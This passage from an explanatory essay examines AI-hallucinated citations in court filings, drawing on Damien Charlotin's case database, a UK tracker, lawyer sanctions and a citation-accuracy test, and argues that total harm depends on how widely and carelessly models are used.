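Courts provide the best public record of the consequences of such errors. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material, most often citations of cases that don't exist. He had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). There were 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by that date.

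Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. The decline is more impressive because AI use seems to have grown. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

The latest figures may still rise. Charlotin's page listed 1,455 cases on 17 May, and he had added 879 more by late November. The quarterly counts suggest that only about 700 of those date from that period, which would mean that many older cases reached him late. The database also covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, apart from a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It omits invented citations that nobody noticed and is less likely to include the subtler mistakes that Hicks describes, such as arguments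 that hurt the client.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted 1,058 American cases in the database at the start of June, about 60% of them involving people who represented themselves. That leaves more than 400 involving lawyers, who have a professional duty to check. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which has reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

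The penalties can be serious. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California attorney from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. He had relied on inaccurate and fictitious citations in three filings. Such citations also make work for courts, since somebody has to look up every case. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, hallucinated at a rate of 6.57% in a test of legal citations. If each citation had that chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a brief with 20 citations would have only a 26% chance of containing no errors. Newer models also cite more cases per document, including less familiar ones that take longer to verify.

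Charlotin nevertheless thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". American federal courts alone had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. Neither figure gives an error rate for the models, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing.

The total harm from hallucination depends on how many people use a model, what they use it for and whether they check its output. If a model halves its error rate and ten times as many lawyers rely on it equally carelessly, courts will see five times as many invented cases. The increase would be a good reason to require checks or fine more lawyers, but the model would still have become more reliable.

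Court decisions rarely record whether the model could distinguish the invented cases from the real ones, which is what matters in judging whether it is a general intelligence. Judge Castel didn't need to know this to fine the attorneys in *Mata*, because they were responsible for checking the cases either way.
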